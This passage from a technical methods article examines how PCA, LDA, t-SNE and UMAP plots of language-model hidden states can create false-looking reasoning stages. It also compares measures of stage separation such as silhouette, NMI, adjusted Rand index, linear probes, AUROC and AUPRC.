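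These experiments show that a plot can miss something the network depends on, and that the clusters in it may reflect something simple. In a plot of reasoning steps, the clusters could reflect whether a step contains digits. None of the experiments shows that reasoning stages occupy low-variance directions. The toy network had to output both facts, whereas nobody normally trains a reasoning model to report its stage.

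### Smooth curves from a random walk

Some plots join the hidden states of a trace in order, so that the reasoning appears to travel from one region to another. PCA can produce a similarly smooth path from a purely random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random jump. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random jumps are almost always nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two points on the walk is roughly proportional to the number of jumps between them. All long walks therefore have nearly the same shape, and their PCA plots look nearly the same.

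Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived that picture. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than jumps, the share of variance on component *k* is

ρ*ₖ* = 6 / (π²*k*²)

This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, or 76% together, which their text rounds up to about 80%. After *t* of *n* jumps, the coordinate on component *k* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). The walk therefore moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while on the second it moves to the opposite end and returns. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 jumps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

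Suppose we label the first third of such a walk "planning", the middle third "calculation" and the last third "checking". Scaled to run from 1 to −1, the first component falls from 1 to 0.5 during planning, from 0.5 to −0.5 during calculation and from −0.5 to −1 during checking. The plot shows three colours on separate stretches of a smooth arc. The arc turns halfway, which could be mistaken for a change of strategy, although every jump was random. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about such turning points in its plots of how models change during training, and treats one trend as meaningful only because a separate measurement also shows it.

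This can happen even if the path is not an exact random walk. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by Shinn showing that PCA produces wave-like components from any data that change smoothly over time or space. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that these "phantom oscillations" can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance.

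The parabola is a risk mainly when the researcher fits PCA to a single trace. If the researcher pools many independent random walks, each moves in its own direction, so they share no arc. Averaging the traces step by step before fitting brings the problem back, because the average of independent random walks is another random walk. If many separate traces follow the same arc in a pooled plot, that is good evidence that their hidden states drift in a common way as a trace goes on. It does not establish whether they drift with the stage or only with position.

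The shares of variance also need to be compared with those of a random walk. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) searched for a single input vector from which a language model could reproduce a whole text. They lengthened the text one token at a time and adjusted the vector at each stage, so the vector traced a path. For one path of 1,000 tokens, two components explained 65.7% of the variance, while a random walk in a space of thousands of dimensions would give 76%. Across models, 30 to 100 components explained 99% of the variance, and by the formula above a random walk needs about 60. These figures alone therefore don't show whether a path is orderly or random.

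For a fairer comparison, the researcher can shuffle the jumps between successive hidden states in the real trace, add them up again from the same starting point and repeat the PCA, perhaps a thousand times. Each shuffled path has the same two ends as the original and differs only in the order of its jumps. If the shuffled paths give an equally smooth arc, and the stage labels separate just as well when attached to the same positions along it, the plot is not evidence of stages.

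Shuffling is not always enough. Hidden states may keep returning to the same region, in which case the real path wanders less than the shuffled ones. A better comparison is then a walk with a pull towards its centre,

*x*ₜ = (1 − α)*x*ₜ₋₁ + random jump

where α = 0 gives the ordinary random walk and α = 1 gives unrelated points. The researcher can set α to match how quickly real hidden states lose their resemblance to earlier ones.

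The comparison path must also have as many steps as the real one. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures how directly hidden states travel through a trace by dividing the distance between the first and last states by the length of the path. For a random walk of *n* equal steps, this ratio is about 1/√*n*, so a walk of 100 steps scores about 0.1 and one of 10,000 scores about 0.01. Harder problems produce longer traces, so their paths look less direct. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness across six reasoning models was −0.73 before correction for length and +0.41 afterwards.

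### Discriminant axes

LDA uses the labels to look for directions in which the stages differ a lot compared with the spread inside each stage. It needs two matrices. The between-class matrix *B* is the covariance of the stage averages, weighted by the number of steps in each stage. The within-class matrix *W* is the covariance of the steps around the average of their own stage. The first LDA axis is the direction *w* that maximises

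*w*ᵀ*Bw* / *w*ᵀ*Ww*

and all the axes satisfy *Bw* = λ*Ww*. With only two stages, whose averages are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the solution is *w* = *W*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₂), up to length.

In the example with topic, position and stage, the ratio is 0 for the first two directions and 9/1 = 9 for the third. LDA therefore selects the third direction, which PCA left out.

With *C* stages, there are at most *C* − 1 discriminant axes, because the stage averages, measured from the overall average and weighted by class size, must add up to zero. Two stages give only one axis, so the vertical axis of a two-dimensional plot must be chosen by another method. Three stages give up to two axes, which a single plot can show. The eight operations used by Jeong and colleagues give up to seven, so two operations that overlap in a plot of two axes may still separate along another.

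Software also usually rescales the axes of an LDA plot so that the spread within a stage is 1, which can lengthen distances. A gap in the plot may therefore be narrower in the full space, which cannot happen with PCA.

### Why random labels separate

LDA's weakness is that it estimates the spread within each stage from the same points it separates. With *n* steps and *C* stages, the matrix *W* has rank at most *n* − *C*. If the hidden state has more dimensions than that, LDA can find directions along which the spread within each stage is zero and the ratio is infinite, like the direction that separated the 60 random points labeled by coin toss. Three randomly labeled groups then collapse to three dots in the plot. With 4,096-dimensional hidden states, this is possible for almost any sample of up to 4,097 steps.

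Researchers often reduce the hidden states with PCA before applying LDA, which weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose coin tosses divide *n* steps into two equal groups and the researcher keeps *p* components. A cut halfway between the groups on the LDA axis will correctly sort about

Φ(√(*p* / (*n* − 1 − *p*)))

of those same steps, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With 128 components, the results are as follows.

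| Steps used to fit LDA | Sorted correctly, same steps | Sorted correctly, new steps |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 100% | 50% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% |
| 300 | 81% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 50% |

A plot based on 200 steps would show two well-separated groups with a little overlap, much as a reader might expect from real stages.

### Fitting on some problems and plotting others

The remedy, as the last column of the table suggests, is to fit the axes on one set of problems and plot steps from another. The split should be by problem because steps from the same trace share a topic and much of their wording. If some of those steps are used for fitting and others for plotting, features peculiar to that trace can still make the stages look more separate under LDA. Everything estimated from data, including the mean used to centre the states and any scaling, should come from the fitting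 set alone.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to steer reasoning, follows this rule by fitting its scaling and PCA on training questions only. It keeps at most 128 components, and never more than *n* − 1 for *n* training states, since *n* centred points span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. This second limit would not stop LDA from overfitting. With 60 training states, LDA could still use 59 components, enough to separate any labelling of those states perfectly, and the overfitting would show only on new questions.

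Real separation persists on new problems, though it shrinks. Suppose the three-direction example gains 125 directions of pure noise, and the researcher fits LDA on 200 steps. On new steps, the error is about 4%, compared with the ideal 0.13%. If the labels are random, accuracy falls from 91% on the fitted steps to 50% on new ones. Showing the fitted and new steps side by side lets readers see how much of the separation came from overfitting. However, if planning also comes early in the new problems, its position can still separate it from the later stages.

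The same procedure should also be run with shuffled labels. If the classes still separate on new problems, information has leaked between the two sets. Jeong and colleagues ran a random-label control and plotted only held-out spans. They also repeated the test without LDA, using 128 principal components and the differences between class averages. For Qwen3-8B, this gave an average AUROC of 0.938, practically the same as the 0.937 with LDA. For Google's Gemma4-31B, leaving out LDA lowered the score from 0.899 to 0.872.

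## Nonlinear maps: t-SNE and UMAP

PCA and LDA compute each plotted coordinate from a fixed set of weights. t-SNE and UMAP instead give each step a dot on the plane and move the dots until steps that are close in the full space are, as far as possible, close on the plane too. The groups are often tidier than in a PCA plot of the same hidden states, but the plot is harder to interpret because the axes have no meaning and a dot's place depends on every other step in the data. t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new step, as Liu, Ma and Zhong point out in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2025), so a researcher can't simply fit it on some problems and plot others, which was the remedy for LDA.

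### How t-SNE arranges the dots

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, first turns distances into weights. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the hidden states of steps *i* and *j*, step *i* gives step *j* the weight

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every step except *i*. The weights that one step gives out add up to 1. Take two planning steps and two calculation steps, with squared distances of 1 within a stage and 3 between stages. If σᵢ = 1, each step gives 58% of its weight to its partner and 21% to each of the other two.

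The researcher does not set σᵢ directly. Instead, they choose a perplexity, and the program finds the σᵢ for each step that satisfies

−Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*) = log₂(perplexity)

The perplexity setting is roughly the number of neighbours each step has, since a step whose weight is divided equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The same setting applies to every step, including those in rare stages. If the data contain only 12 checking steps and the perplexity is 30, some of each check's weight must go to steps from other stages, however distinct the checks are.

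The program then averages the two directions, so that for *n* steps *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*. It computes a matching quantity for the dots. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots,

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *r*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. The function 1/(1 + *r*²) falls much more slowly than the exponential in the first formula. It drops to 1% of its maximum at a distance of about 10, while exp(−*r*²) gets there at 2.1. A plane has far less room than a space of 4,096 dimensions, and this heavy tail relieves the crowding by letting moderately distant steps sit far apart. It also widens the gaps between groups.

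Finally, the program moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

A large *p*ᵢⱼ pulls two dots together and a large *q*ᵢⱼ pushes them apart. Separating two close neighbours raises the loss a lot, but placing two distant steps 40 units apart instead of 20 barely changes it.

There are many arrangements that no small move improves, and the one the program reaches depends on where the dots start. Most programs therefore begin with early exaggeration. For the first few hundred rounds, they multiply every *p*ᵢⱼ by a constant, often 12, which pulls neighbours into compact clumps before the dots spread out. The constant has a large effect on the picture. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work in which varying it produced a range of maps, including some like UMAP's.

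### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe their method as building a network of neighbours and then laying it out on the plane. Each step *i* links to its *k* nearest neighbours with weights

*w*(*i*→*j*) = exp(−max(0, *d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / *s*ᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and the program sets *s*ᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ *k*. All other steps get a weight of zero. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, even if it is very far away. If two steps give each other weights *a* and *b*, their link has strength *a* + *b* − *ab*, so 0.5 and 0.2 combine to 0.6.

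For the dots, UMAP uses a similarity *v*ᵢⱼ that falls with distance much as t-SNE's does. It then reduces the cross-entropy

Σ [ *w*ᵢⱼ log(*w*ᵢⱼ / *v*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *w*ᵢⱼ) log((1 − *w*ᵢⱼ) / (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ)) ]

The term with 1 − *w*ᵢⱼ penalises dots that sit close together without being neighbours. t-SNE has no such term and gets its repulsion from the sum over all pairs in *q*ᵢⱼ. UMAP doesn't need that sum, so it can estimate the repulsion from a random sample of dots and runs much faster. McInnes and colleagues mapped 3 million word vectors in about 200 minutes, while a widely used t-SNE program needed several days.

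They also argue that UMAP preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, but recommend considering other methods when that arrangement is the main interest. Some of the difference may come from the starting positions. UMAP normally starts from a layout computed from the network, whereas t-SNE programs have often started from random positions.

### Size, density and gaps

The size of a group on either map is a poor guide to how much its hidden states vary. If the states of one stage are ten times as spread out as those of another, and the stages are far apart, t-SNE's σᵢ is ten times as large for the spread-out stage, so the weights are the same and both stages look equally compact. UMAP's *s*ᵢ has much the same effect. McInnes and colleagues derive UMAP from the assumption that the data lie evenly on a surface, and they rescale the distances around each point to make this approximately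 true, which largely removes differences in density.

The width of a gap is just as unreliable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give a case where the best possible map has an exact formula. Half of the points share one location and the other half share another, 1 unit away. On the best map each half becomes a single dot, and the distance between the two dots is

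√(exp(1 / 2σ²) − 1)

This depends on σ, and therefore on the perplexity. With 100 points, the same data give a gap of about 4.2 at a perplexity of 60, 1.8 at 80 and 0.9 at 95. Each point shares its location with 49 others. If the perplexity is below 49, no weight passes between the halves, so nothing pulls the two dots together and the gap depends on when the program stops. Therefore, if a plot shows checking further from planning than calculation is, that is no evidence that the same is true in the hidden states.

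### Perplexity, neighbour count and seed

When the perplexity is too small, t-SNE breaks groups into fragments. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping round clouds and mapped them at perplexities of 5 and 50. At 5, the map showed many small, meaningless clumps. At 50, the clumps were gone, but t-SNE split the points into two separate groups and placed those from the overlap at the groups' edges. They then added one point and moved it in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one group to the other. If hidden states changed gradually from planning to calculation, t-SNE could create a similar gap in the middle of the transition.

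Such breaks can occur even at a large perplexity. At a perplexity of 150, t-SNE split 1,000 points from a smooth, rolled-up sheet into two pieces. Methods for choosing a perplexity can also give different values. For one set of mouse brain cells, the methods that Liu and colleagues compared gave 10, 95 and 145.

UMAP's neighbour count plays a similar role. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, low neighbour counts produced structure that was only sampling noise. The problem shrinks as the data grow, and they advise care with fewer than 500 points. A study of reasoning steps can easily have fewer than that. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack in the plot. They consider it essentially cosmetic, but a low value can make the same data look more clustered.

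The random seed can affect the starting positions and, in UMAP, which dots repel each other. McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP gave more consistent maps than t-SNE when they mapped only part of a set of a million blood-cell measurements. Consistency is useful, but a consistent method can repeat the same distortion every time.

### What a separated plot implies

Bergam and colleagues report that Linderman and Steinerberger, and later Arora, Hu and Kothari, proved that t-SNE draws round, well-separated clusters as separate clusters. If reasoning stages formed clusters of this kind, a properly run t-SNE plot would show them. A plot that mixes the stages is weaker evidence against clusters of other kinds. Bergam and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues, who found real data sets that did not meet the conditions of the proofs and whose clear clusters t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable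 tuning.

The guarantee does not hold in reverse. The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that hardly differ. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set, any division of it into groups and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another data set whose silhouette score is ε times the original and which has exactly the same stable t-SNE maps at every perplexity. For two groups of equal size, they also proved that a family of data sets, with silhouette scores covering every value between 0 and 1, all share one map on which the groups are perfectly separated.

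The reason is that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. For a constant *C*,

exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*C* / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−*C* / 2σ²) appears in the numerator of *p*(*j*|*i*) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. It therefore doesn't change the weights at any given σ, and the program selects the same σ with or without it.

In the example with squared distances of 1 within a stage and 3 between stages, the distances are 1 and √3, so the silhouette score is (√3 − 1)/√3 ≈ 0.42. Adding 100 to each squared distance lowers the score to (√103 − √101)/√103 ≈ 0.01, because each step is now almost as far from its own stage as from the other. The partner's share of each step's weight is still 58%, and t-SNE produces the same map.

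Something close to this happens in high-dimensional data, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In the first section's 4,096-dimensional example, that amount is about 8,192. If the two stages differ by 40 units instead of 4, steps from the same stage are still about 90.5 apart and steps from different stages are about 99 apart, so the silhouette score is only 0.09. But the gap between stages adds 1,600 to the squared distance, which is about ten times the random variation in the squared distances from any one step. Nearly all of a step's close neighbours therefore belong to its own stage, and t-SNE should draw two separate groups.

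Whether this is a fault depends on what the plot is used to show. A classifier could tell the two stages in this example apart perfectly, so t-SNE is filtering out noise that hides a real difference, a benefit Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But a reader would be badly wrong to infer from the plot that steps from different stages are several times further apart than steps from the same stage. With the original difference of 4 units, only a little over half of a step's close neighbours come from its own stage, so t-SNE would probably mix the two stages even though a classifier can still tell them apart.

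To test this on real data, Bergam and colleagues used measurements of 2,638 blood cells to build an artificial data set with far weaker clusters. The t-SNE plots of the two data sets were almost indistinguishable. The artificial data kept the same ranking of distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The plots therefore showed correctly which cells were neighbours, but not how much closer they were than the rest.

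Researchers often reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact equality, since PCA discards some of the added distance, but in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, data with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots. PCA can also remove a difference between stages, which t-SNE then can't recover.

Almost identical data can also give very different plots. Bergam and colleagues proved this for any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points. There is one data set that can give the first map and another that can give the second, and their squared distances agree for every pair of points to within any chosen tolerance, such as 1%. The proof adds a constant to the squared distances in each data set, large enough to make all the distances nearly equal. In a demonstration with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, they got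 strikingly different plots by changing the distances very slightly.

They designed these changes to produce the chosen pictures, so ordinary measurement noise would not normally turn one picture into another. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and small differences between them can then determine the whole map.

UMAP has a similar property, but for distances instead of squared distances. Its formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every distance leaves its network unchanged. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on their artificial blood-cell data, it drew much the same clusters in different positions. UMAP was also highly unstable on nearly equidistant points.

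### One added point and hidden outliers

Adding one point to a dataset can remove two clear clusters from its t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the two clouds. When they added a point at the average of all the others, the separation disappeared. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

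The added point does so much damage because it is close to all the others. In 2,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the squared distance between two points from the same cloud is about 4,000, but the squared distance from a point to the average is only about 2,000. The average is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every point, and t-SNE gives it weight that would otherwise go to neighbours in the same cluster. At a perplexity of 1, the average gets all the weight. For that case, Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot distinguish data with a silhouette score of 0.42 from data with no clusters once each dataset includes its own average.

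This could happen by accident in a study of reasoning steps, for example if a researcher includes the average state to mark the centre of the plot. States averaged over very long steps might also lie near the centre and become neighbours of many others. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but adding several such points could change its clusters considerably.

Conversely, t-SNE hides extreme points. Each step's weights on the other steps add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is thousands of units away, so some other dots always pull on its dot. Bergam and colleagues proved that on a large map the gap between a lone dot and the rest can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE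 mixed them together. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they used t-SNE to map a network's activations for photographs of objects, such as trucks and deer, together with those for images of textures, which the network had not seen in training. Some of the textures appeared inside tight clusters of objects. A reasoning step that belongs to none of the labelled stages could likewise appear inside one stage's cluster, and a reader could not tell from the plot that it was out of place.

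### What no flat map can keep

Some of these errors would remain with any method. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies how many dimensions a map needs to keep neighbours close and everything else further away. If a step has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another, then on a plane all six dots must lie within some distance *r* of the step's own dot and more than *r* from each other. Seen from that central dot, any two of them must be more than 60° apart, and only five such dots fit around a circle. In thousands of dimensions there is room for many more, as the added average point showed.

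To preserve almost any possible network of neighbours among *n* points, a map provably needs a number of dimensions that grows at least in proportion to log *n*, even if its distances need not obey the usual rules of geometry. In ordinary space, if a single cut-off distance must separate neighbours from non-neighbours exactly, the map needs roughly *n*/15 dimensions, or more than 60 for 1,000 points. The problem usually remains even when the points form clear clusters.

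This result does not establish how bad any particular plot is. "Almost all networks" counts every possible network equally, but hidden states do not form a random network. Networks in which every point has the same small number of neighbours are also much easier to draw in ordinary space, though they still typically need more dimensions as *n* grows. The result is consistent with the guarantee for well-separated clusters, because a map can separate the clusters and still get many of the neighbours within each one wrong.

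### Exploration or evidence

Biologists have argued for years about how far to trust these maps. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable even for exploring data. In data on gene activity in single cells, they found that the maps strongly distorted distances and often misrepresented neighbours and clusters. Defenders reply that the maps preserve cluster structure well enough to be useful for exploring data. *Cluster and then Embed* says these methods are generally recognised as the most successful for displaying clustered data. *FUnc-SNE* (2025), which presents a faster method of the same family, advises users to treat each map as "one partly correct, yet potentially misleading representation".

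Part of this dispute is about what the maps are for. Distorted distances do little harm if a researcher uses a plot only to suggest a hypothesis, such as that checking differs from calculation, and then tests it on the hidden states themselves. False clusters waste time even in exploration, but they do the most harm when a later analysis treats the map's coordinates as data.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, may have run into this. They recorded activations from a neural network that decodes radio signals and searched about 40,000 samples for clusters. In the last layer they examined, a clustering program found 139 clusters covering about 19,000 samples, and some of the clusters corresponded to very strong or very weak signals relative to the noise. When they used UMAP to reduce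 the activations to five dimensions before clustering, the same program found 1,176 clusters covering about 24,000 samples, but these clusters had no clear physical meaning.

They suspect that UMAP split a structure that was really continuous. They have no independent record of the true structure to confirm this, but the instability of the results supports it. In another layer, they raised the minimum cluster size from 13 to 15 to 17, and the number of clusters after UMAP went from 218 to 2 to 142. Without UMAP, it was 2 each time. Yet their two-dimensional UMAP plots showed a continuous path from weak signals to strong ones, so UMAP can preserve a continuum in one setting and apparently break it in another.

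### Checking a map

The simplest check is to redraw the map with different random seeds and settings. Five seeds at each of three perplexities (10, 30 and 100), or three UMAP neighbour counts (5, 15 and 50), give 15 plots, which fit on a page. Groups that appear in only a few of them are not worth interpreting. The researcher should choose the settings for the main plot before colouring the dots by stage, so that the labels do not influence the choice. Some UMAP software can take the labels as input, and a plot made that way needs the same safeguards as LDA.

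Neighbour precision and recall measure how well a map keeps neighbours together. For each step, the researcher lists its *k* nearest neighbours in the full space and its *m* nearest on the map. Precision is the share of the *m* that are also among the *k*, and recall is the share of the *k* that are also among the *m*. If *k* is 15, *m* is 30 and the lists have 9 steps in common, precision is 30% and recall is 60%. A random map of 600 steps would give about 2.5% and 5%. Low precision means the map has put unrelated steps side by side, and low recall means it has separated neighbours.

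A similar test for a particular gap in the map is to count the pairs of nearest neighbours in the full space that lie on opposite sides of it. If there are many, the map has probably split a continuous group. But none of these counts can detect the effect of an added constant. Bergam and colleagues' artificial blood-cell data had the same neighbours as the original, so any given map would have the same precision and recall for both datasets. Only the distances in the full space show how weak the clusters are.

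Liu and colleagues offer two scores that can be computed for each dot without labels. The perturbation score measures how far a dot moves when its hidden state changes moderately and all the other dots stay still. It is high where the map has created a false boundary. On the misplaced texture images, its average AUROC was 0.75, which is useful but far from perfect. The singularity score measures sensitivity to very small changes, and high values scattered across a map suggest that the perplexity is too low.

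Both scores assume that adding or removing one point hardly affects the others. This assumption held when Liu and colleagues removed points from four data sets, where the typical change was between 3% and 7%. It fails for the point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean of the data, so the scores may miss the problem such a point causes. A more direct test is to remove the few steps that appear most often among other steps' nearest neighbours and redraw the map.

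It also helps to run the same program on data that have no clusters. To make an artificial step, the researcher can draw *n* random numbers *g*₁ to *g*ₙ from a standard normal distribution and compute

average state + (*g*₁*x*₁ + … + *g*ₙ*x*ₙ) / √*n*

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the centred hidden states. Repeating this *n* times gives a single cloud with the same expected average and covariance as the real data. If t-SNE or UMAP draws islands from this cloud at the same settings, islands in the real plot are not evidence of clusters.

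Shuffling each coordinate separately across steps is a cruder alternative. It also destroys the correlations between coordinates, so the artificial data spread over more dimensions than the real data. Shuffling just the stage labels changes only the colours of an ordinary t-SNE or UMAP plot. This can't reveal false clusters, but it lets readers see how much apparent grouping they would find in random colours.

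## Measuring separation in the full space

A researcher can measure separation directly on the hidden states, without a two-dimensional plot. The usual measures detect different kinds of separation, so the same data can score near zero on one and near perfect on another.

| Measure | What it compares | Score if hidden states are unrelated to stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Distances within a stage and between stages | About 0 |
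| Neighbour purity | A step's stage and the stages of its nearest neighbours | The stage's share of all steps |
| Normalised mutual information (NMI) | Stages and clusters found without the labels | Above 0, and higher with more clusters |
| Adjusted Rand index | Stages and clusters found without the labels | 0 on average |
| Linear probe accuracy | True stages and a linear classifier's predictions for new steps | At most the share of the commonest stage |
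| AUROC | A classifier's scores for steps inside and outside a stage | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | The same scores, with more weight on the highest | The stage's share of all steps |

### Distances and neighbours

For step *i*, let *a*ᵢ be its average distance to the other steps of its own stage. Let *b*ᵢ be its average distance to the steps of another stage, taking whichever stage gives the smallest average. The step's silhouette is

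*s*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

and the score for the whole data set is the average over all steps. The distances must come from the full hidden states. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) does this with vectors from a model's last hidden layer. A silhouette computed on plot coordinates measures the plot, including distortions like those that Bergam and colleagues found in t-SNE maps.

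Neighbour purity is the share of a step's *k* nearest neighbours that belong to the same stage, averaged over steps. It depends only on which steps are nearest, so a small but consistent difference in distance can give a high purity. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) calls a weighted version precision. It uses the weights that t-SNE or UMAP gives each pair of steps before placing any dots. In the earlier example of two planning and two calculation steps, each step gave 58% of its weight to its partner, so precision is 0.58. If precision is high but the map still looks mixed, the problem is in how the dots were placed. If precision is low, no arrangement of the dots is likely to help.

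Precision tends to be higher for very small neighbourhoods, so van der Hoorn and colleagues pair it with recall, the share of the other steps in a step's stage that are among its neighbours. In reasoning traces, a step's nearest neighbours are often the steps just before and after it, which tend to share its stage. Purity is therefore more informative if it counts only neighbours from other problems.

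### Agreement between clusters and stages

A clustering algorithm such as *k*-means divides the steps into groups without using the labels. To compare the groups with the stages, let *p*ᵣₛ be the share of steps in cluster *r* and stage *s*, and let *p*ᵣ and *p*ₛ be the shares in that cluster and in that stage. The mutual information is

*I* = Σ *p*ᵣₛ log(*p*ᵣₛ / *p*ᵣ*p*ₛ)

which measures how much knowing a step's cluster reduces uncertainty about its stage. The entropy of the stages, *H* = −Σ *p*ₛ log *p*ₛ, is the uncertainty at the start. NMI usually divides *I* by the average of the two entropies, one for the clusters and one for the stages, so that a perfect match scores 1.

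Normalized mutual information (NMI) rewards an algorithm for making too many clusters, as Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) explain in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. If every step is its own cluster, the clusters reveal nothing about the stages, yet the mutual information *I* reaches its maximum. With 600 steps in three equal stages, NMI would be 2 log 3 / (log 600 + log 3) ≈ 0.29. Random clusters also score above zero on average, because mutual information cannot be negative. These biases changed which algorithm appeared best when Jerdee and colleagues compared algorithms for finding communities in networks. They recommend subtracting a correction for the number and size of the groups, then dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone.

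The adjusted Rand index works with pairs of steps. The plain Rand index, *R*, is the share of pairs on which clusters and stages agree, either by putting both steps together or by keeping them apart. If *E* is its expected value for random clusters of the same sizes, then

adjusted Rand index = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

which has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Suppose one cluster holds two planning steps and one calculation, and another holds one planning step and two calculations. Each cluster has a clear majority, but *R* is 7/15 and *E* is 7.8/15, so the index is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

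Mutual information has a similar correction, which subtracts its average over random clusterings. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey) discusses why this correction is needed. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016) noted in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that there was little guidance on choosing between the two adjusted measures, so people often used both. Reporting both takes little extra work, and either is better than plain NMI.

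### Linear probes, AUROC and AUPRC

A linear probe gives each stage *c* the score *w*꜀ · *h* + *b*꜀, where *h* is the hidden state and training sets the weights *w*꜀ and the constant *b*꜀. It predicts the stage with the highest score. Accuracy, the share of new steps the probe labels correctly, can mislead when one stage is much more common than the others. If 85% of steps are calculations, a probe that always answers "calculation" is 85% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each stage, so with two stages this probe would score 50%.

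The probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between the two stages' average states, because they also cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run would produce the correct answer. The median cosine similarity between the probe's weights and a vector almost identical to the difference between the class averages was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

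AUROC and AUPRC use the scores instead of the final predictions. Suppose the classifier is meant to detect checks, which make up a fraction π of the steps. For a score *t*, let *F*(*t*) be the share of other steps that score at least *t*, and *G*(*t*) the share of all steps that do. As McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show,

AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

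AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of *F*(*t*)/*G*(*t*)

where both averages run over the scores of the true checks. Take ten steps, two of them checks, which the classifier ranks first and fourth. AUROC is 0.875 and AUPRC is 0.75. If there were 80 other steps instead of eight, with the same quarter of them ranked above the second check, AUROC would still be 0.875 but AUPRC would fall to 0.55. Studies in which checks are more or less common therefore can't compare their AUPRCs directly.

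AUROC is a better default than AUPRC for comparing layers, even when one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues reject the common claim that AUPRC is better in that case, and found in a review of over 1.5 million papers that authors often repeat it without a citation. Correcting one misordered pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a monitor that passes its highest-scoring steps to a human reader. AUPRC can also favour groups in which the positive class is common, so if checks are more common in hard problems, selecting a layer by AUPRC may favour one that works mainly on hard problems.

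### A silhouette near zero with almost perfect decoding

The first section described two round clouds of planning and calculation states in 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose their averages were 10 units apart instead of 4. Two states from the same stage would still be about 90.5 apart, and two from different stages would be about √8,292 ≈ 91.1 apart. The silhouette score would be about 0.006, which looks like no separation.

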